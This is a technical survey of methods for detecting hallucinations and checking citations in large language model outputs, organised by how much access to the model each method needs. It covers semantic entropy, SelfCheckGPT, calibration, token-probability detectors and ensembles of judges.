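# Techniques for verifiable and attributable outputs from large language models, by level of access to the model

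## What is checked, and what each level of access allows

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It writes with the same fluency whether or not its statements are true, and it often cites sources that do not support what it writes. Researchers have developed many techniques for catching these errors. Some put the same question to the model several times or compare its claims with documents; others read the model's internal activity or retrain it. The techniques differ in accuracy and cost, but it is most practical to start with the access each one requires, because most people use the leading models through commercial interfaces that return little besides text and cannot use a method that needs more.

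### Facts, sources and repeated answers

Suppose a user gives a model two documents, a NASA fact sheet with the Moon's dimensions and a museum page about the Apollo 11 landing, and asks for a short description of the Moon with sources. The model writes that the Moon is about 3,475 kilometers across, citing the fact sheet. It adds that the Moon circles Earth about every 27 days and that people first walked there in 1968, citing the museum page for both claims. The fact sheet does give the diameter. The orbit figure is right, but neither document mentions it. The landing year is wrong, and the museum page gives the correct year, 1969.

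Factuality means that a statement is true, and faithfulness means that the documents in the model's prompt support it. The diameter is both factual and faithful, the orbit is factual but unfaithful, and the year is neither. If the museum page had misprinted the year as 1968, the model's answer would have been faithful but false. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is either false or unsupported by the sources it was given, so the orbit and the year are both hallucinations.

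Other definitions of hallucination give different counts. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as anything outside the set of all acceptable answers to a question. Its formalism compares strings of characters, so a correct answer in unexpected words would count as an error, a flaw the paper acknowledges. The paper also uses "faithfulness" to mean obedience to the user's instructions, which is different from agreement with a source. Differences in definition alone make published hallucination rates hard to compare. A study that counts only false statements would find one hallucination in the Moon answer, while a study that also counts unsupported statements would find two.

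The term "faithfulness" also applies to explanations. If the model adds that it took the year from the museum page, that explanation is faithful only if the page actually caused the model to give that year.

Verification means testing whether a statement is correct or supported. The main method is the entailment test, in which a model judges whether one text supports another, contradicts it, or does neither. Here the fact sheet supports the diameter, while the museum page contradicts the year and neither supports nor contradicts the orbit. A language model that grades support, or quality in general, is called an LLM judge, and it can be wrong too.

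Consistency is agreement among a model's answers to the same or equivalent questions. If a user asks ten times for the year of the first Moon walk and gets 1969 seven times and 1968 three times, at least three of the answers are wrong. But a model that answers 1968 all ten times is consistent but wrong. Consistency is therefore only evidence that an answer is true, though sometimes good evidence, and checking it requires only asking the model repeated questions.

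### Two meanings of attribution

Attribution here means tracing claims to sources, not identifying who or what wrote a text. The word still covers two separate lines of research. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them and describes both in one notation. It pairs a stretch of the output, *z*, read in the context of the question and the rest of the answer, with a source, *s*, from some collection. A scoring function *v*(*z*, *s*) rates how well the source fits, and the pair counts as an attribution when the score reaches a chosen cutoff. The kind of attribution depends mostly on *v*.

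Corroborative attribution names a source that supports the output, whether or not the model used it. The scoring function compares the output's content with the source's. The strictest version requires the words "3,475 kilometers" to appear in the source, a looser one accepts a paraphrase, and the most common one checks whether the claim follows from the source. None of these checks involves the model, so the fact sheet would support the same sentence equally well if a different model had written it.

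Contributive attribution names the input or training data that caused the output. For training data, Worledge and colleagues define it by what would change if the model were retrained without source *s*. Most existing methods measure the change in loss, which training minimizes and which is high when the model assigns the text a low probability. Worledge and colleagues point out that loss can change considerably while the meaning of the answer stays the same, and they propose comparing the answers themselves. Suppose the original model gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If the model trained without *s* answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", then *s* contributed, because the more precise claim no longer follows. If it answers "3,475,000 meters", then *s* did not. The same reasoning extends to a document in the prompt, where the experiment takes far less computation because it only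 requires deleting the document and asking again.

Each kind of method provides information that the other doesn't. A citation checker would catch the conflict between "1968" and the museum page but wouldn't help the developer find out why the model wrote that date. The cause might be many training pages about Apollo 8, which flew around the Moon that year, and only a contributive method could find them. But contributive methods sometimes flag training documents unrelated to the output's content, as Worledge and colleagues note, so someone still has to check whether the flagged pages contain the error.

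Two measures of citation quality are used throughout this literature. Citation recall, which Worledge and colleagues call coverage, is the share of claims needing support that get it from their cited sources. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. The Moon answer scores one in three on both. If the model had not cited a source for the year, precision would have risen to one in two and recall would have stayed at one in three. Neither measure shows whether the list of sources is complete, which matters for a claim about a drug because a reader may want every relevant trial, not just one that agrees.

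### How a model produces text

The program first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes them. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector.

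The model uses its final hidden state to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After the words "People first walked on the Moon in", it might assign 0.80 to "1969", 0.12 to "1968" and the remaining 0.08 to all other tokens combined. Software then picks a token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one. The model would therefore wrongly write "1968" about one time in eight. A setting called temperature can make the likeliest tokens more or less probable before the software picks one. Interfaces usually report probabilities as natural logarithms, or "logprobs", so 0.80 appears as −0.22 and 0.12 as −2.12.

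The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that control each step of the model's computation. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model answers. Anyone who has the weights can also compute gradients, which measure how much a result, such as the probability of "1968", would change if a weight or hidden state changed slightly.

The 0.80 is the probability of the token "1969", which can differ from the model's confidence that the landing took place in 1969. A correct answer could also begin with "July" or "the", which would lower the probability of "1969" without making the model any less certain of the year. Training that rewards guessing over admitting ignorance can also raise the probability of a false answer.

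### Black-box, gray-box and white-box access

Methods for finding errors fall into three groups according to how much access to the model they need. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (Wilson and Akrout, 2026) uses the standard labels for these groups. With black-box access, the user can only send prompts and read the text that comes back. Gray-box access adds the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. White-box access adds the weights, hidden states, attention and gradients, and lets the user retrain the model. It usually requires running the model on one's own hardware.

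The labels describe access to the model under test. Wilson and Akrout's detector runs finished text through a second, open model and reads that model's hidden states. It still counts as black-box because it takes only text from the model under test.

Two other kinds of access don't fit on this scale. One is permission to fine-tune a model through an interface, which means continuing its training on new examples. The customer uploads the examples, the company runs the training on its own machines, and the customer can then query the modified model but never sees its weights. Someone with otherwise black-box access can therefore change the weights, which the usual labels reserve for white-box access. The other is access to the training data. If a company publishes a model's weights but not its training data, nobody outside the company can identify the training document behind an answer, however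 closely they inspect the weights.

### What commercial interfaces return in late 2026

The leading models no longer commonly provide token probabilities through their commercial interfaces, although Wilson and Akrout describe these as commonly available. OpenAI's *Changelog* for September 3, 2026 lists GPT-6 Astra as not supporting log probabilities. As of late November, OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* said that requests must leave out the logprobs settings unless reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering, is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer the "none" setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that they can still return probabilities with reasoning switched off.

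Log probabilities have been unreliable even where they are available. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum from spring 2026, developers reported getting log probabilities for the chosen tokens from GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, but requests for two or more alternatives per token produced server errors on several of these models. Even if these errors were fixed, the probabilities would still describe the model in its non-reasoning mode, which may not be the mode whose answers the user wants to check.

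Anthropic offers less access. Its compatibility layer, which lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude models, ignores requests for log probabilities and always returns that field empty, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. The layer returns one answer per request, so ten samples take ten requests. Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1. Methods based on variation among answers still work, but without the low-temperature reference answer that some of them use for comparison. The layer also omits the model's reasoning text, though Anthropic's native interface can return a summary of it. Black-box access to a reasoning model may therefore not include everything the model wrote.

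The evidence for Google is thinner and older. In the Google developer forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting log probabilities, and a reply confirmed that Gemini's OpenAI-compatible interface did not yet support them. The exchange dates from 2025 at the latest and does not show what Google's native interface returns.

Fine-tuning through an interface is also becoming less available. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organizations that had never used it, and on July 2 to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. No customer will be able to start a new fine-tuning job after January 6, 2027, but existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock still offers fine-tuning for some models. In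 mid-2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed several of Amazon's Nova models and Claude 3 Haiku. Anthropic had announced fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku in *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). That model was small for its time and is far less capable than current models.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download, so anyone with sufficient hardware can read every probability and hidden state and can retrain the model. But their findings apply to that model. A detector that relies on an open model's hidden states cannot be used on a closed model, whose hidden states are not available to outsiders.

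### Which strategy needs which access

In the table below, "user" means anyone who can send prompts, and "developer" means the organization that trains the model. A user who downloads an open-weight model can use most of the methods a developer can, except those that need the original training data or influence over the original design. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching for documents and placing them in the prompt before the model answers. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's hidden states.

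| Strategy | What happens | Least access needed | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Ask the same question several times and compare the answers | Black-box | User |
| Token-probability scores | Flag answers to which the model gave low probability | Gray-box | User, where the interface returns probabilities; developer |
| Ensembles and judges | Compare or grade answers with several models | Black-box access to each | User |
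| Retrieval | Put documents in the prompt, or check the finished answer against them | Black-box, plus documents to search | User |
| Citation | Prompt or train the model to name sources | Black-box to prompt; fine-tuning rights or weights to train | User; developer |
| Attribution to the prompt | Remove parts of the prompt and measure how the answer changes | Black-box for a rough version; probabilities make it finer | User |
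| Probes | Read signs of error from hidden states | White-box | Developer; user of an open-weight model |
| Training data attribution | Estimate which training examples influenced an output | White-box, plus the training data | Developer; outsiders only where weights and data are both public |
| Fine-tuning | Train further on examples of accurate, cited or withheld answers | Fine-tuning rights or weights | Developer; user of an open-weight model; some customers |
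| Adversarial training | Train a model, or a separate verifier, on inputs built to make it fail | Fine-tuning rights or weights of whichever is trained | Developer; a user for their own verifier |
| Architecture | Build the link between output and source into the design | Control over design and training | Developer |

Most research on citing evidence has used methods that require the least access to the model. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on generating text with evidence. They counted 126 approaches that draw on outside documents and only 25 that rely on what the model learned in training, and most of those 25 only test how well existing models cite from memory. Among the approaches that use outside documents, 58% retrieve them before the model writes, 18% look for sources afterwards, 20% use documents that the user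 supplies, and 4% let the model search while it writes. Only 45% of the papers train a model.

### Measuring a detector: AUROC and calibration

Most methods for finding errors produce a risk score for each answer. Accuracy is a misleading way to judge these scores when errors are rare. For example, FELM, one of the datasets that Wilson and Akrout use, contains 4,427 labeled sentences, of which 785 are hallucinated. A detector that labeled every sentence correct would be right 82% of the time without finding any of the hallucinations.

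AUROC avoids this problem. It is the chance that a detector scores a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one. If two wrong answers have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer scores higher in five of them (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is five sixths, or about 83%. Ties count as half, so the detector that passes everything gets 50%, the same as guessing.

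AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten leaves it unchanged. It therefore cannot show whether a score of 0.4 means a 40% risk. That depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that gives ten answers at 80% confidence is calibrated at that level if eight are right, and overconfident by 30 percentage points if only five are.

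A model can easily have one property without the other. If it attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, it has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 50%, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Which property matters more depends on the use. An editor with time to check only twenty of two hundred claims needs a good ranking. A system that practices abstention, declining to answer when its confidence falls below a fixed level, needs good calibration, or it will decline too often or too rarely.

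## Repeated answers and token probabilities as signs of error

### Asking the model for its confidence

The simplest way to get a risk score for an answer is to ask the model for one. The user asks for an answer and a probability, from 0 to 100, that the answer is correct. This takes one request and only black-box access. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the model writes its reasoning, then the answer, then the number. Because the number is generated text, it may not match how often the model is right.

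To measure how closely it matches, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *ConfidenceBench*, including GPT-5, the newest of the OpenAI models tested. They used 200 four-choice questions, which they kept private so that no model could have trained on them. Some needed spatial reasoning or exact arithmetic, others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and the rest asked for things a model could hardly know, such as the color of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day.

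The measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A model that guesses at random and states 25% each time gets 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%.

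The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, but it does show that the better models' stated confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.143. Its actual score was lower, which is only possible if it tended to state higher confidence when it was right than when it was wrong.

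Stated confidence is least reliable on hard questions, where users need it most. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on difficult tests, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Small models can be much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Their stated confidence therefore varies too little to be used to rank answers.

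A model's hidden states may indicate its accuracy better than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one direction in the hidden states tracks accuracy well, while stated confidence follows a separate, nearly perpendicular direction. The paper's method reads the accuracy signal and shifts the stated confidence toward it, which requires white-box access.

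### SelfCheckGPT: comparing an answer with other samples

A user can ask the same question again and see whether the answer changes, instead of asking the model to rate its answer. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) developed this into a method for checking long answers. They assumed that a model tends to repeat facts it has learned, while invented details differ between samples.

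Suppose a model has written a short biography. The user requests the same biography 20 more times, with enough randomness for the text to vary. The method then asks a language model whether each new biography supports the first sentence of the original, say "She was born in Leeds". A yes counts as 0 and a no as 1, and the average is the sentence's risk score. If five of the 20 new biographies don't support the sentence, it scores 0.25. The method scores every sentence this way, so it can show which parts of the answer are doubtful.

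Other versions use the same samples but compare them differently. One uses a small entailment model and averages the probability of contradiction across the samples. Another, BERTScore, takes less compute and measures how similar the words are in meaning.

Manakul and colleagues tested these versions on 238 biographies written by GPT-3, in which people had labeled 1,908 sentences. About 73% of the sentences contained an error. They scored each version by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, averaged over stricter and looser cutoffs. Random flagging would therefore score about 73%. BERTScore reached 82.0%, the entailment model 92.5% and the yes-or-no prompt 93.4%, so most of the gain over random flagging came from better tests of whether the samples support a sentence, rather than from sampling alone.

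The best version requires a lot of computation. Checking a biography of eight sentences, the average length, takes 20 more biographies and about 160 yes-or-no judgments. Manakul and colleagues listed this computational demand among the method's limits.

### Semantic entropy

For short answers, semantic entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are across the different meanings of a model's answers, ignoring their wording. It is zero when one meaning has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more meanings.

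The user first samples several answers to one question. An entailment test then compares them, and two answers go into the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. "1969" and "It happened in 1969" belong together as answers to "When did people first walk on the Moon?", although the bare number entails nothing by itself. The software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. If *p*(*C*) is the probability of group *C*, the score is:

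SE = −Σ *p*(*C*) ln *p*(*C*)

If seven of ten sampled answers mean 1969, two mean 1968 and one means 1970, the group probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the semantic entropy is about 0.80 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten answers with different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Ten answers that all mean the same year give 0 even if that year is wrong, because the score measures only disagreement among the answers.

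*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) rescales the score to between 0 and 1 by dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1. The first set of answers then gets a confidence of 0.65, which is easier to read but still doesn't mean a 65% chance of being right.

Semantic entropy is called discrete when each *p*(*C*) is estimated by counting, as in the example. This version needs only black-box access. The other version needs gray-box access because it uses the model's probabilities for its answers, adding them up within each group and dividing by the total for all groups. Suppose each of the seven "1969" answers has a probability of 0.8 after adjustment for length, the two "1968" answers have 0.5 each, and the "1970" answer has 0.4. The group sums are 5.6, 1.0 and 0.4, which become 0.80, 0.14 and 0.06 after division by 7. The entropy falls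 from 0.80 to 0.62 nats because the majority answer's share is now 0.80, up from 0.70 by counting.

The best-known test is in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). They used six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school arithmetic. Some questions came with reference passages, which they withheld because the models made too few mistakes with them. Each model gave ten answers per question to calculate the entropy and one low-temperature answer to be graded. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 79.0%, compared with 68.7% for a classifier trained on hidden states, which needs far more access. The discrete version of semantic entropy, which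 doesn't use token probabilities, performed about as well as the version that does.

They also adapted the method to longer text by extracting 150 factual claims from 21 biographies written by GPT-4, having a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampling three new answers to each question. They used questions rather than regenerating the sentences because one new sentence might mention the person's family and another their job. Discrete semantic entropy again beat the alternatives they tried.

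Grouping can fail when answers differ in precision. Asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The entailment test put these in separate groups because the year does not entail the day, so the method flagged a correct answer as a possible error.

Farquhar and colleagues limited their claim to what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random draw might have given a different answer. They said the method does not cover errors a model makes every time, such as misconceptions it learned in training. The 79.0% score is for detecting wrong answers of every kind, and they took this as a sign that arbitrary errors were a large share of all errors made by models at the time.

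### Perplexity and other scores from token probabilities

Where the interface returns token probabilities, they come with the answer, so no extra generation is needed, and the arithmetic is easy. Bouchard and Chauhan describe the common scores, which they label "white-box" though the scores need only what this report calls gray-box access. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, but this shrinks with every token and so penalizes long answers. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, corrects for length. It equals 1 if the model gave every token a probability of 1.

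Averaging can also hide a single improbable token. If an answer has nine tokens with a probability of 0.95 and one, the year, with 0.20, its perplexity is 1.23. An answer in which all ten tokens have a probability of 0.81 has the same perplexity, although only the first answer has an obvious point of doubt. Some methods therefore score an answer by its least probable token.

Length-normalized entropy combines token probabilities with repeated sampling. It is the average negative log probability per token of each sampled answer, averaged over the samples. Dividing by length often helps in practice, but Farquhar and colleagues note that it has little theoretical justification.

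All these scores rise with uncertainty about the facts, but also when the same answer can be worded in several ways. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to "1969", "In 1969" and "It was in 1969". The entropy over these strings is 1.03 nats. A second model that gives the same probabilities to "1969", "1968" and "1970" also gets 1.03, although only its score reflects uncertainty about the year. Grouping the answers by meaning before computing entropy gives 0 for the first model and 1.03 for the second. In the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, length-normalized entropy without grouping had an AUROC of 69.1%, ten percentage points below semantic entropy.

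One way to avoid the wording problem is to ask the model to judge its own answer, then measure the probability of a single token in its reply. This method is called P(True), or self-evaluation. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues tested, the prompt lists the sampled answers, then gives the main answer and asks whether it is (a) true or (b) false. The score is the probability of "a". The prompt also included up to 20 labeled examples. The method averaged 69.8%, no better than plain entropy, but it improved with model size, and they thought it might become more competitive in very capable models.

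### Detectors that read a single answer

Newer detectors try to get more information from a single answer by learning from labeled examples. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes one called GURI, which uses both the token probabilities and the identities of the tokens they belong to. Earlier detectors used only the probabilities, so they could not distinguish a model split evenly between "big" and "small", which is uncertainty about the facts, from one split evenly between "big" and "huge", which is uncertainty about style.

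For each position in the answer, GURI takes the ten most likely tokens and their probabilities. It identifies each token by a fixed vector of random numbers, which a small neural network combines with the token's probability. A second network uses the whole sequence to estimate the chance that the answer is correct. Goldshtein and colleagues trained GURI on about 8,000 answers for each model and dataset. The random vectors worked at least as well as vectors that encode meaning, and all of the gain came from the identities of the tokens the model did not choose.

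On three open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, GURI had a mean AUROC of 79.1%, compared with 72.1% for LOS-Net, the best numbers-only detector. On the closed model GPT-4.1, the mean AUROC rose from 67.4% to 71.8%, with no gain on one of the three datasets.

The detector transfers better between models than between tasks. When trained on one open model's answers and applied to another's, it beat LOS-Net under the same conditions in 17 of 18 cases. When moved between questions asked alone and questions that came with a document, it fell to about 53%, barely above guessing. A user with a new kind of task would therefore need new labeled answers.

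The scores on open models also need to be read with care. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer as a string of characters, and a short string can match by accident. The software also kept each model generating up to 100 tokens even after it had marked the end of its answer, and counted matches in the extra text. GURI also needs token probabilities, which the newest commercial interfaces no longer provide, or provide only with reasoning switched off.

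The black-box detector by Wilson and Akrout also uses a single answer but needs no probabilities. It passes the finished text through an open model, which turns each token into a vector. Wilson and Akrout use labeled examples to fit two linear rules for predicting the next vector from the current one, one rule on correct text and the other on hallucinated text. The detector adds up each rule's prediction errors on a new answer and flags the answer if the rule fitted on hallucinations predicts its vectors better by more than a chosen cutoff.

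The results differ widely between datasets. On summaries from the HaluEval collection, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of hallucinations caught and the share of correct texts passed) ranged from 80.1% to 99.3%, depending on which open model supplied the vectors. On FELM, which covers mathematics, science and reasoning, it was between 63.5% and 68.4%, about the same as asking the 2023 version of GPT-4. This gap suggests that HaluEval's hallucinated summaries differ from its correct ones in ways other than accuracy. Wilson and Akrout also report each result at the cutoff that gives the best value, which a user could not know in advance.

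Wilson and Akrout's comparison with SelfCheckGPT doesn't support the claim that their method matches the best sampling methods. On the GPT-3 biographies, their best version scored 85.3% against 82.0% for SelfCheckGPT, but 82.0% is the figure for the BERTScore version. The entailment and prompt versions scored 92.5% and 93.4% in the original tests. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Wilson and Akrout held out only 32 biographies for testing. Their method does need much less computation once someone has labeled the examples.

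### Errors that stay the same

SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy work only if a model's errors vary from sample to sample, and many don't. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. Among the nine Qwen and Llama models they tested, larger models made far fewer errors that varied than smaller ones did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Repeated sampling may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

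Tan and colleagues then ran the standard detectors on each kind of error separately, using four models and two datasets:

| Method | AUROC on errors that vary | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 82–92% | 36–54% |
| Token probability | 65–86% | 46–63% |
| P(True) | 67–85% | 53–75% |

The collapse of semantic entropy is expected almost by definition, because these errors were selected for agreement across repeated answers. The drop in the other two rows is more worrying, because those methods don't depend on disagreement. A model tends to give high probability to a mistake it always makes, and it often endorses the mistake when asked. P(True) held up best of the three. Different models seldom share these errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong, which supports using a second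 model.

The problem is more common on some tasks than others. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B gave identical outputs in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher figures. It tested three OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-5.4, and one open Llama model on seven tasks, including answering questions about financial texts and reading amounts off handwritten checks. Depending on the task, all samples fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations. On GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 48% to 62%.

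Part of this failure probably comes from the grouping, though. Pawar and colleagues turned each answer into a vector and grouped answers whose vectors were similar enough, instead of using an entailment test. Two amounts that differ by one digit have very similar vectors, so the grouping hid variation between the answers. When they scored the same GPT-5.4 samples with a measure that keeps small differences instead of sorting answers into groups, AUROC rose from 50% to 77% on the checks and from 49% to 75% on the financial summaries.

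One proposed method combines disagreement between samples with token probabilities. One of its scores, TopK, adds the average entropy over the candidate tokens to the variation in average token probability between samples. GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate per token, so TopK could use only the variation between samples, but it still reached 56% to 81%. TopK often failed on the hard cases, where all the samples for a hallucination fell into one group. Depending on the dataset, it rated between 21% and 56% of these hallucinations as more certain than a typical correct answer. A classifier trained on both kinds of signal led or tied for the lead in 11 of 26 pairings of model and dataset, and came within five points of the best method in 20. The ranking isn't settled, because each dataset had 200 or fewer questions and the margins of error overlapped everywhere.

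*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* instead proposes training the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain. This requires the ability to fine-tune the model.

Repeated answers can also differ without being wrong. In tests by Pawar and colleagues, the accepted answers to a question about how many jurors sit in a criminal trial include 6, 7, 12 and 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that gives a different correct number each time gets a high risk score.

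### The cost of repeated sampling

Drawing ten samples means generating ten answers and, with a reasoning model, ten rounds of reasoning as well. Grouping the answers takes further computation. The procedure of Farquhar and colleagues needs 18 entailment judgments when all ten answers agree (nine comparisons, each in two directions) and 90 when they all differ. In *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of 16 detectors, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that gathering the evidence often accounts for most of the resources a detector uses, so comparing detectors on accuracy alone leaves out much of what a user would want to know.

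Drawing more samples does not reliably help. Pawar and colleagues tried between 3 and 20 samples and got the best average with 10, though the best number varied by task. The best temperature also varied. Their combined classifier scored 70% on ambiguous questions at a temperature of 0.5 and 46% at 1.2, but on questions that require linking several facts it scored 63% at 0.5 and 71% at 1.2. Recent Claude models reject temperatures below 1, so their users could not use the 0.5 setting.

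Single-answer detectors such as GURI avoid repeated requests but need labeled answers, and GURI also needs token probabilities. With white-box access, a probe can also avoid repeated sampling by predicting semantic entropy from hidden states.

### Confidence after post-training

For some models, the share of repeated answers that agree is a good estimate of the chance that the most common answer is right, so if seven of ten agree, that chance is about 70%. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested this measure of confidence on four datasets, using models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

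Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of why base models can be calibrated. Suppose that, for a certain class of questions, a base model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning but is right on only 60% of them. Shifting some probability away from the favored answers would lower its loss. If that adjustment is easy to learn, training should already have made it and removed the mismatch. The adjustment is easy only if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to end up with each answer. They proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss, but they partly assume that training makes the easy adjustments.

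The theory predicts two exceptions, and the experiments confirm both. Reasoning step by step breaks the calibration because the model cannot predict, before it reasons, what answer it will reach. Instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning also breaks it, because this training rewards good answers and no longer teaches the model to match the probabilities of text. Commercial chat models have generally been trained this way, and many also reason before they answer, so agreement among their samples is not a reliable estimate of the probability that an answer is right. Agreement may still be useful for ranking answers, but to convert it into a probability, a user would have to check it against questions with known answers from the same kind of task.

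Developers could try to restore the link between agreement and correctness in training. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) samples a group of answers to each question and gives two rewards, one for correctness and one that shapes agreement among the answers to match correctness. It aims to make right answers repeat and wrong ones vary, the pattern that SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy rely on.

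*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrases of the same questions and found the chat version more sensitive to phrasing. Asking a closed model the same question in several wordings may therefore expose disagreement that repeating one prompt ten times would miss, and it requires only black-box access.

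## Combining several models and judges

Asking one model repeatedly cannot expose a mistake that it makes every time, but another model may not make the same mistake. This is the main reason for using an ensemble, a combination of several models or detection methods. An ensemble can put one question to several models and take the most common answer, have several LLM judges grade the same answer, or run several detectors on the same answer and merge their scores. These methods help less when the members of the ensemble often make the same mistakes.

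### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose three judges each give the wrong verdict on 20% of answers. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time, and exactly two are wrong 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6% of the time. The majority is therefore wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as a single judge. If the three judges always err on the same answers, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, so the two extra judges add cost without improving accuracy.

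Real judges fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two checkers. If they accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then:

P(both accept it) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two checkers are each wrong 20% of the time, they are both wrong on the same item 4% of the time when their errors are independent and 20% of the time when their errors are identical. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the rate is 8.8%, more than twice the independent rate.

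The formula also shows why choosing a checker from a different model family may achieve little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using probes to read each model's verdict from its hidden states. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a user would do better to look for an accurate checker than for an unrelated one.

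### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On a leaderboard of four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company were more likely to agree when both were wrong. So were more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for company and size. Models with independent errors may therefore become harder to find as models improve.

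These figures are consistent with the small overlap that Tan and colleagues found between Llama and Qwen, because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. A second model can catch many of the first model's errors by answering correctly, and still tend to give the same wrong answer when it also makes a mistake.

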